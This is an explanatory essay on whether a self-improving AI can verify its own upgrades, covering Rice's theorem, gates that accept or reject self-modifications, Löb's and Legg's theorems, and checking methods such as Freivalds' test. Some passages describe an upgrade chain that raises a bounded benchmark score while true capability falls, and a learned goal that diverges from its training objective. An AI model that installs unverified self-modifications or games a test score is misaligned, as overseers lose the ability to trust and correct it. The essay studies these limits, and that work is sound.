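# Can an AI check itself as fast as it grows more complex?

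## The question and the two answers to it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system produces a better version of itself, which then does the same. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, John von Neumann and the statistician I. J. Good. Good wrote in the 1960s that a sufficiently capable machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". This requires each machine to be better than the one before, and something has to establish that at every step.

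Suppose an AI system has written a new version of its planner, the component that takes a goal and returns a sequence of actions for reaching it. The new planner runs faster and handles longer plans, and the system must decide whether to install it. A mistake here is worse than an ordinary bug because the system will use the new planner for everything it does afterwards, including its next upgrade. How would the system know that the new planner is sound?

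### Proof, test and review

"Sound" means little until somebody writes down what a planner must do. A specification states precisely what a program must do, so that people or machines can check the program against it by proof or testing. For the planner, it might require that, given any goal and any set of permitted actions, the planner return a sequence of permitted actions that reaches the goal or report that none exists. A precise specification can still leave out something that matters, as this one does by accepting a plan that takes a thousand years.

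If the system has a specification for the planner, it can try to prove the planner correct. This is called formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers, including those nobody will ever try. Testing takes less work, since it only involves running the planner on a selection of problems and checking the plans it produces. But passing ten thousand tests doesn't guarantee that the planner will handle the next problem correctly. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket blew up 40 seconds after launch because its flight software converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. A test exposes that kind of error only if its inputs include a large enough number.

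Review means reading the code and looking for mistakes. It needs no formal specification, but it depends on the reader's attention, and readers miss mistakes even in small programs. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, recalled that fifteen researchers and graduate students examined a snippet of about 30 lines over about six months before anyone noticed a race condition, an error that appears only when parallel processes act in a particular order.

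Self-verification means that a system uses any of these methods to check that its own code, weights or next version does what it should. The gate is the procedure that then accepts or rejects a proposed change.

### What "complex" can mean

Whether checking gets harder as a system grows depends on what is growing, and "complexity" is an ambiguous word for it. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply about self-improving systems, Yudkowsky (2006) took back the way he had used the word four years earlier. Four meanings of the word matter for the planner, and one can increase while another decreases.

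Lines of code are the easiest to count. Omohundro put the space shuttle's flight control software at about 1.8 million lines and Windows Vista at 50 million. The number of lines is roughly the amount a reviewer has to read.

A program's reachable states are the distinct configurations it can get into while it runs. Their number can grow far faster than the code, since each additional bit of memory can double it. With 100 bits, there can be up to 2<sup>100</sup> configurations, about 10<sup>30</sup>. Only thirty lines of parallel code were too hard for fifteen readers because events could happen in so many orders.

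If the new planner is a neural network, its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are learned numbers that nobody can read as code. A short program can train and run a network with billions of weights, so replacing a large hand-written planner with such a network would cut the lines of code but make review harder.

The last meaning is the length of the shortest program that would produce the system. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy reports a result by Matthew Mahoney about this measure. In Mahoney's formal model each program outputs its successor, so anyone can specify version n by giving the first program and the number n. Writing down n takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, or 20 bits for the millionth version, so the system hardly becomes more complex by this measure, however long its code gets. But a checker has to establish what the millionth version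 does, and knowing how to generate it isn't enough for that. The result also assumes that nothing comes in from outside, so it doesn't cover a system that learns from new data.

### The case that checking gets easier

Stephen Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build self-improving software, gave one of the fullest versions of the optimistic argument in 2007. He began with how bad people are at programming. By a standard estimating formula, a million-line program takes about 5,600 person-months, or about nine lines of working code per programmer per day. People also cannot follow all the paths execution might take. The 30-line race condition convinced him that people should not decide when code is correct, and he went further and concluded that they should not write software at all.

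Omohundro proposed that machines write the code instead. A synthesis system would take a formal specification of the task, the likely distribution of inputs and a formal description of the hardware, and produce code that is provably correct and as fast as possible. He then applied the same approach to the system's own code. A self-improving system, as he defined it, has formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on, so it can reason about a change to itself before making it. It would then submit each proposed change for checking along with a proof that the change is correct.

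In another talk that year, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) acknowledged the worry that someone who understands today's version of a system "might not understand the new version". He answered that a self-improving system has reason to look for its weaknesses in advance and remove them, whereas evolution removes only weaknesses that have actually harmed an animal. He gave the example of a bird that spent a month attacking its own reflection in a car bumper, a situation its ancestors had never met. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, added that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the formal statements of what they prefer, from modification. A careless upgrade could make a system lose its utility function, so such a system has a strong motive to check its upgrades carefully.

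Chip design gave the argument some practical support. Around 2006, proving a computer chip correct required both human insight and computer algorithms. A machine with both abilities could invent large designs without being overwhelmed by the number of cases, and still check each step with extreme reliability. Its goals might then stay fixed through a long series of rewrites of itself.

The final step is feedback. A better reasoner finds better proofs, so each upgrade strengthens the checker that will examine the next. This resembles what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which Yampolskiy summarises as the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design future AIs. The optimist about checking needs the same assumption about the capacity to verify them, which does not follow from Chalmers's thesis because designing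 and verifying are different tasks.

Earlier steps in the argument are weak too. Omohundro said that no system of the kind he described existed yet. The "vulnerabilities" in his argument are mainly defects in preferences and beliefs, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A system could have none of these defects and still have an overflow error in its planner. A system with a motive to find its errors may also be unable to find them.

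The specification also has to come from somewhere. Omohundro himself complained that software requirements change all the time and that a tiny change can force a complete redesign. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) relays Lou Steinberg's view that automatic programming faded as a research field because a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the real world to understand a specification much simpler than the program itself.

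Even with a perfect specification, the gate that approves changes can fail. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that, much like Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, change themselves only after finding a proof that the change is safe. If the reasoning such an agent may use about its successors is too powerful, that reasoning becomes inconsistent, and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. If the reasoning is too weak, the agent rejects obviously good ones. *Vingean Reflection*, also by Fallenstein and Soares, covers the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

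### The case that checking gets harder

Pessimists first doubted whether machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and only later whether they could check themselves. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size would produce simpler and simpler machines, while those above it could each produce something more complex than themselves. Hall credits him with calling the obstacle the "complexity barrier", and describes how decades of disappointment led to a dictum, the "bootstrap fallacy", that no machine can keep improving itself without limit. The standard examples were AM and Eurisko, two learning programs by Douglas Lenat that worked well at first and then stalled.

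Hall himself reached the opposite conclusion. By the same reasoning, he argued, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. He also argued that the scientific community, unlike any single scientist, seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, so a community of AIs at the level of research scientists could keep improving. His material is weak evidence about verification either way. He says AM and Eurisko hit a ceiling because their search stopped finding good new things, which is a different failure from being unable to tell whether a new thing works.

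Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the doubt to checking itself. His simplest point is that a bug that does not hurt performance is hard to detect, so it survives the upgrade, and the next version adds bugs of its own. Yampolskiy compares this to the build-up of mutations in living things and expects that the errors could eventually reach a critical mass. One possible result is that the system misjudges the next generation, so the check itself no longer works. The mechanism is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and the analogy leaves out repair. Errors pile up only if each generation adds more of them than it removes.

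A second argument is that a system that starts out able to analyze itself completely could lose that ability by improving. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and as a system becomes more complex, it "may take exponentially more intelligence" for the system to understand itself. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, because a system cannot lift itself by its own bootstraps. In support, he argues that a system that simulates itself in full uses all its memory on the simulation and has none left to record the result. That holds for complete simulation, but a proof need not simulate anything. For example, a programmer can show that a loop always stops without running it.

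Testing is also difficult, because nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's level and because an upgrade to a general system usually makes it better in one area and worse in another. It is unclear, for example, whether a version that plays better chess but worse poker is an improvement. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any interesting property of arbitrary programs, but he concedes that it does not apply to programs designed with a specific goal in mind.

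Two well-known remarks from outside this literature also suggest that checking gets harder as a system grows more complex. The programmer Brian Kernighan observed that debugging is harder than writing a program, so someone who writes code at the limit of their cleverness is not clever enough to debug it. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, used the term "complexity brake" to describe how each advance in understanding an intricate system makes the next one harder. Kernighan's remark applies closely to the planner, because the old system has to check the most sophisticated planner it can write. The stronger reasoner that the optimist relies on is available only after the new version is approved, and if the new version checks itself, a flaw in its reasoning can corrupt the verdict.

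A further obstacle is that modern AI learns its goals as well as its skills. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that an AI training a successor could copy its own objective function, the formula that scores behaviour during training, and still have no guarantee that the successor would pursue the same goals. He cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, and the AI learned to pick up every key. In a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An examiner who had seen only the training environment could not have told whether its goal was to open chests or to collect keys. To make a successor pursue its real goals, an AI would first have to interpret them, and they are spread across billions of parameters. Human researchers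 face the same problem, and the AI would have no obvious advantage over them.

None of this shows that self-improvement must stall. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* discusses the worry about accumulating bugs and reaches roughly the same conclusion as Sotala did earlier, that the limits to prediction are real but AI could still substantially exceed human intelligence. That conclusion is about capability, and a system could surpass people at most tasks while having faults that neither it nor they can find.

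### A yardstick

Both arguments lack a rate. Omohundro gives no figure for how fast the power to check would grow, and Yampolskiy says "exponentially" without deriving it. Simple arithmetic can illustrate what a figure would have to look like, but it is not a measured law.

Suppose a system grows in size by a factor c with each generation, and the effort of checking a version of size S to a fixed standard is proportional to S<sup>k</sup>. The next version has size cS, so checking it takes c<sup>k</sup> times as much effort. The system keeps pace if its checking productivity, meaning the amount of checking it can do in a given time, grows by a factor of at least c<sup>k</sup> per generation.

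If c = 3, productivity must triple with each generation when k = 1 and grow ninefold when k = 2. Over five generations, it must grow by a factor of 243 when k = 1 and 59,049 when k = 2. If productivity only triples with each generation when k = 2, the system keeps getting better at checking, as the optimists expect, but each check takes three times as long as the one before.

The exponent k depends on how the system is built and how its complexity is measured. If the rest of the system relies only on a clear specification of the planner, a new planner can be checked alone, and the old results for everything else still hold. Engineers keep k low this way. It helps less when an upgrade changes code throughout the system, and Yampolskiy thinks recursive self-improvement might replace most of the source code from one generation to the next. When complexity is measured in lines of code, finished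 proofs of real software give some idea of k. For a method that has to visit every reachable state, no fixed k is large enough, because ten more bits of memory can multiply the work by 1,024.

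## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

The exponent k describes how the work needed for a check grows, which assumes that the check is possible. Yampolskiy's appeal to Rice's theorem challenges that assumption. If no procedure can tell sound upgrades from unsound ones, faster hardware and better reasoning will not help. Whether the theorem has that consequence depends on which checks it rules out.

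### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop when it runs on that input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then a programmer could write another program, G, that runs H on G's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that G will stop, and stops if H predicts that G will loop forever. H is wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist.

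Turing's result rules out only a method that works for all programs. Many individual cases are still easy. A program that just counts down from ten to zero clearly halts, and automatic tools have proved that certain Windows device-driver routines always return.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning the inputs on which it halts and the outputs it then returns. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. Meeting the planner's specification is a semantic property, because it depends only on the plans returned. The theorem does not apply to a program's length, which is not a semantic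 property.

The proof shows that a perfect checker of planners could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a tool D could decide, for every program, whether it meets the planner's specification. Let B be a planner that meets it. To find out whether some program A halts on input i, we can write a program T that first runs A on i, discards the result and then plans exactly as B does. If A halts, T returns the same plans as B and meets the specification. If A runs forever, T never returns a plan and fails. Running D on T would therefore show whether A halts on i, which no program can determine in general. The same construction works for every other non-trivial semantic property, with B chosen to have the property if a program that never answers lacks it, and to lack the property otherwise.

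Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state a program can reach, but only small systems have few enough states for this to be practical.

### A gate that has to judge every update

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) applies this reasoning to the gate of a self-improving system. In its model, the current system is a program p and a proposed update is another program q. Each program has a true score J, which measures how good it is and may be impossible to compute. The gate reads p and q and must always finish with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, those with J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts all of them.

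Moser and colleagues' first theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let a program score 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own code, guarantees that there is a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program that scores no better than p, so it is not sound. If the gate rejects q, it has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

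An accepted q is "bad" only in the mild sense that it scores the same as p. If the score has a third, lower level, the same construction gives a candidate that makes the system worse once the gate accepts it. For each gate, the theorem gives a candidate that defeats it, but no single candidate defeats every gate. For example, if one gate rejects q, then q always outputs 1, and a second gate could discover this by running q.

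The second theorem also rules out a search procedure that doesn't judge every update but returns one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the list. A generator can defeat any such procedure by putting one candidate first and filling the rest of the list with copies of p. The candidate runs the search procedure on the list, then outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if not. If the procedure picks the candidate, it has picked a program that is not an improvement. Otherwise, the candidate is an improvement that the procedure has missed.

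Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. Because the gate halts on every sequence of flips, a deterministic program can work through all the sequences, compute the exact probability of acceptance and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the defeating candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a person, because the model does not treat people as algorithms, but a system that relies only on self-verification cannot use such a gate.

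Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof tools are classical and that, for a fixed p, their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their contribution is the explicit candidate, the extension to search, and an exact account of which restrictions restore the guarantees. They also formalise their three main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

### What a time limit restores

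The impossibility disappears if the gate evaluates programs only by what they do within a fixed time. Let a program's bounded score be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise, and limit the gate to B proposals, with a time limit for generating each. The gate can then run the old program and every proposal for T steps and return the first proposal that scores higher. This search always finishes, and it always computes the bounded score correctly. The self-referential candidate can no longer prevent this, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate scores 0.

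But this guarantee covers only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises while the true score falls. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and allows T steps for each. The first version solves all ten tasks but takes more than T steps on each, so its bounded score is zero. Each update solves one more task within T steps but can no longer solve another.

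| Version | Fast solutions (bounded score) | Slow solutions | Failures | All solutions (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and the system ends up able to do half of what it could do at the start, even though nothing in the chain refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate. This loss matters if T only reflects how long the gate can wait, but not if users need every answer within T steps, because the slow solutions were then useless to them. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the usual limit for speed and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger one, which would expose the loss. It is an open question how fast the scores could diverge if the proposals adapt to that schedule. The construction shows that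 such chains exist, but not how often they arise.

A bounded gate also has to run each candidate on every input that matters. A planner has far too many possible inputs for that, so the gate has to sample them, and sampling has its own statistical limits.

### Wider claims of unverifiability

Some authors draw much stronger conclusions. Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI will remain safe. It models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have or both lack a given safety property.

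The proof assumes that what the successor computes depends only on what the current program computes, not on how that program is written. It also assumes that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, "keeps its safety status" is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Gumbau Mezquita points this out and describes his result as Rice's theorem one level up.

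He then concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have lasting certification. A small counterexample shows that this does not follow. Let the safety property be that a program always returns an answer. The rule for producing successors compares the current program's answers to inputs 0 and 1. If they are equal, the successor adds 1 to all the current program's answers, and if they differ, the successor never answers. This rule satisfies the assumptions because, for example, it turns a program that returns its input unchanged into one that never answers. If the first program returns 1 for every input, its successors return 2, 3, 4, and so on without end. Each version computes something new, yet a short induction proves that they all always answer. A self-improving system has to check only the versions it produces, and those may be much easier to check than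 programs in general.

Yampolskiy's preprint *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016; Gumbau Mezquita cites a 2017 version in *Physica Scripta*) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Yampolskiy proposes that mathematicians study verifiers, meaning whatever checks a proof, as mathematical objects. He sorts them into types such as individual mathematicians, the mathematical community, software, hypothetical oracles and superintelligent machines. Any of these might make a mistake, so each needs another verifier to check it, and that one needs another in turn. A verifier that checks itself does not end the regress, because an error could cause it to certify itself wrongly.

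Yampolskiy argues from examples and quotations and proves no theorems. His conclusion that nobody can be 100 per cent certain of a proof, a program or an AI is hard to dispute, and he applies it to his own argument, which he calls probably correct. But self-verification could work without certainty if errors stayed rare enough, and he accepts that more checking can keep raising confidence, limited only by the resources people are willing to commit. The regress of verifiers also need not grow longer with each upgrade, since one well-examined verifier can check many versions.

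### Legg's theorem and Löb's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to short programs as much as to long ones, so it does not imply that checking gets harder as a system grows. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved a theorem that does depend on complexity. It concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. As in Mahoney's model, the complexity of a sequence or a program is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor has power n if it learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n.

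Legg's first result is that a predictor of power n must have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, and the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since the program adds only a few lines to it. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Powerful predictors exist, and the simplest ones of power n have a complexity only slightly above n.

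The second result is that every consistent formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, has a threshold m such that the system cannot prove that any particular predictor has power n when n is greater than m. If the system could prove this for n equal to one million, a program could search its proofs in order until it found one about a predictor of that power, then print the predictor. The program would need only the system's axioms and rules and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. The predictor would therefore have a very short description, but by the first result it needs about a million bits. The argument also assumes that the system proves only true statements of this kind. Legg estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system.

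A self-improving predictor that required a proof of greater power before each upgrade would therefore stall, even though better predictors existed. This is better evidence for the pessimists than Rice's theorem, because a designer cannot avoid the problem by building only predictors with proofs. But power n is an extreme requirement, because it covers every computable sequence up to that complexity, however long the digits take to compute. Legg also proves that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose kth digit takes fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> steps to compute for all sufficiently large k. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require the complex predictors. The theorem also allows proofs of relative improvement. A system might prove that a new predictor gives the same answers as the old one in half the time, without proving how powerful either of them is.

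Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, limits what a system can prove about its own reasoning. It applies to formal systems that can express enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, for every statement, that its own proofs are reliable, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones. If an AI installs only successors whose reasoning it can prove trustworthy, it cannot give the general proof it needs for a successor that acts on proofs in the same formal system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and it underlies the dilemma that Fallenstein and Soares described between reasoning that is too powerful and reasoning that is too weak. An AI could still approve successors that reason in a weaker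 system, but over a long line of successors the systems would become weaker and weaker. The obstacle does not arise for a new planner that only returns plans and does not act on proofs of its own.

### Adopting only what comes with a proof

A designer can avoid having to judge arbitrary programs by writing each program together with its proof and having the gate reject everything else. Melo, Máximo and colleagues make this argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI implements its intended objective. They propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.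 In an earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they acknowledge that they rephrase established theorems and make no empirical contribution.

Melo and colleagues require systems that always halt, and Gumbau Mezquita objects that this moves the difficulty elsewhere. An algorithm can in principle check any one finite system of this kind by exhaustive search. But a self-modifying AI might turn into any finite system, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds for all of them. The objection is correct, but a gate only needs a proof about the next version, when that version arrives.

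Such a gate receives each candidate with a proof and runs a proof checker on the proof. Checking a finished proof always takes finite time, so the gate never has to solve the halting problem. If somebody submits the planner T from the proof of Rice's theorem, the gate accepts T only if it comes with a proof that A halts. Otherwise the gate rejects T without determining whether A halts. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works on this principle.

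But the gate has to reject some changes that really are improvements, and Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many of these. A program could list all the pairs (p, q) for which the gate's formal system contains a proof of improvement, but no program can list all the true improvements. In some of them the old program scores 0 only because it runs forever, and no program can list all the programs that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many true improvements, a program could add those to the list of provable ones and so list every true improvement, which is impossible.

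For example, suppose a new planner uses a shortcut that gives correct plans as long as a certain mathematical conjecture is true, and the conjecture is true but nobody has proved it. The new planner is faster than the old one and never makes a mistake, but the gate must reject it until a proof of the conjecture is found. If the gate's formal system is too weak to prove the conjecture, the gate will never accept the planner.

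Rice's theorem doesn't determine how serious the loss is. A gate that refuses infinitely many good upgrades might still accept nearly every upgrade an engineer would think of, or it might refuse most of the good ones. A designer can also recover some of what the gate refuses. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output of an unproven system while it runs and substitutes a safe default if the output fails. The gate then needs a proof only for the filter, provided that the unproven system always halts. But the combined system runs more slowly, the default may be of little use, and somebody has to specify which outputs are acceptable.

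The gate may also reject an improvement that has a proof. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a system that must attach a proof to every action cannot take a safe action whose proof is longer or more complex than the checker allows. How often that happens depends on how quickly proofs grow as the programs they are about grow, and none of these theorems gives a figure for that.

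## When checking an answer is cheaper than finding it

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. For many problems, checking a proposed answer takes far less work than finding one. This is the main theoretical reason to think a modest checker could keep up with a much stronger system.

### Certificates, NP and coNP

On 18 March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could confirm the length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* By June 2003 the researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 the proven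 minimum reached 855,597, the length of Helsgaun's route.

The question "is there a tour of at most 855,597 units?" belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence that makes the answer quick to check. Here the certificate is the tour. "Short" and "quick" mean the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve within such a time limit without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

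The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. One example is "Is every tour at least 855,597 units long?", because a single shorter tour would prove that the answer is "no". The fourteen months went into proving that the answer is "yes". If NP and coNP were the same class, every "yes" answer to such a question would have a short certificate too. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, which would imply that P and NP also differ.

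### Showing that a program has no bug

Suppose the new planner always stops within a fixed time, so the undecidability of the halting problem does not apply. If the planner has a bug, an input on which it fails is a short certificate of that bug. A checker can run the planner on that input and confirm that the plan uses a forbidden action or misses the goal. If the planner wrongly reports that no plan exists, the certificate must also include a plan that works.

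"The planner has no bug" is a claim about every input, so no single run can establish it. For time-limited programs in general, deciding whether such a claim is true is as hard as any problem in coNP. Unless NP equals coNP, no proof system has a short proof for every bug-free program. But this limit applies to the worst case. A proof that a sorting program works can fit on a page, even though the program accepts more lists than anyone could ever test.

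Better search algorithms have not changed this. The standard test problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Programmers can translate the search for a bug in a time-limited program into 3-SAT. Trying every assignment takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the hypothesis, but the exponent still grows almost as fast as n, so the algorithms remain far from polynomial (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*). They are also useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026) improved the proven bound for Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint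 written with Anthropic's Claude models. For lists with as many conditions as variables, he calculated that even the improved bound beats the best earlier methods only above about 2<sup>420</sup> conditions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### State explosion

Programs called model checkers can examine every state a system can reach instead of looking for a proof. But the number of possible joint states multiplies with each added component, which is called the state explosion problem. A system of 20 components with 10 states each can have 10<sup>20</sup> joint states, and a machine that examined a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Adding one more component of the same size would make the system 5 per cent larger and the search ten times longer.

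Engineers can sometimes avoid most of this work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who spent twelve years mainly on formal methods, reviews the main techniques. One of them uses symmetry, so it doesn't help with systems that have none. If the 20 components are interchangeable and all connected to one another, only the number in each state matters, which leaves 10,015,005 cases. If they form a ring, rotating it reduces the number of cases by a factor of at most 20, to about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

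Other techniques have drawbacks too. A checker can leave out details of the system, but it may then report errors that the real system cannot make. It can also use compact formulas that each represent a huge set of states, but a formula's size can change greatly with the order of its variables.

Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes this situation, because "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". He does expect AI to help in limited ways. For example, small edits sometimes cause an automatic verifier to fail on code it previously verified, and an AI agent could adjust the settings and annotations until the proof succeeds again.

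### Freivalds' test

For some problems, a checker can test an answer with much less computation than it would need to find one, even without a certificate. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications. For n = 1,024 that is 1,073,741,824. Volker Strassen's faster method, published in 1969, needs 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

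Suppose an untrusted program returns a matrix C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two results always agree. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, so the whole test takes about 3n<sup>2</sup>, or 3.1 million for n = 1,024. The schoolbook method takes about 340 times as many.

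For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), A times B times r is (22, 50) and C times r is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. The test also catches it if r is (1, 1), but misses it if r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), because these multiply the column containing the error by zero.

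A wrong matrix passes for at most half of the possible lists. If C has a wrong entry in some column, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position matching that column. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results, so the gap cannot be zero for both lists. Each independent trial therefore at least halves the chance of missing an error. Twenty trials bring that chance below one in a million and take about 63 million steps, while the schoolbook method takes 17 times as many. The lists must be unpredictable, because a program given them in advance could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

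Doubling n multiplies the work by four for the test and by eight for the schoolbook method. If the size S is the number of entries in a matrix, the exponent k is 1 for the test and 1.5 for recomputing the product by the schoolbook method.

How much faster it is to check a matrix product than to compute it depends on how fast matrix multiplication can get. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that OpenAI claimed in November 2026 that the number of steps cannot grow more slowly than n<sup>2.25</sup>. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2. If OpenAI is right, the advantage of checking grows at least as fast as n<sup>0.25</sup>, a factor of about 32 at n = 1,000,000. If Sun is right, the advantage could almost disappear for very large matrices. OpenAI's result had not yet been independently reviewed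 when NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* appeared.

### Program checking

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checking, a general approach to testing individual answers. Their checker tests a program's answer to one input and may run the same program on other inputs. It must almost always accept if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost always report a bug if the answer being tested is wrong. Not counting the time the program takes to run, the checker must be faster than any known way of computing the answer, so that it cannot just repeat the work.

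One example is a program that decides whether two networks of points and lines are the same, meaning that relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose the program reports that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels and has the program compare the result with G. If the networks are different, a correct program returns "same" when the checker picked G and "different" when it picked H. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. A false report of "different" therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. If the program reports "same", the checker calls it again to construct a matching between the labels, then verifies the matching directly.

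The checker uses the program only to get answers to more inputs. The checker's own work grows with the size of the networks and the number of rounds, however complicated the program is. But each round requires another run of the program, and approving one answer doesn't show that the program will handle the next input correctly. Somebody also has to find a relation between answers that a wrong program would violate, and many tasks have no known relation of this kind.

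### Interactive proofs

The exchange about networks works even if the party answering the questions can adapt its answers to earlier rounds. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined such exchanges, called interactive proofs, in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with limited computing power and access to random numbers questions the prover. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), an honest prover must have a high probability of getting a true claim accepted, and any prover, honest or not, must have only a small probability of getting a false claim accepted.

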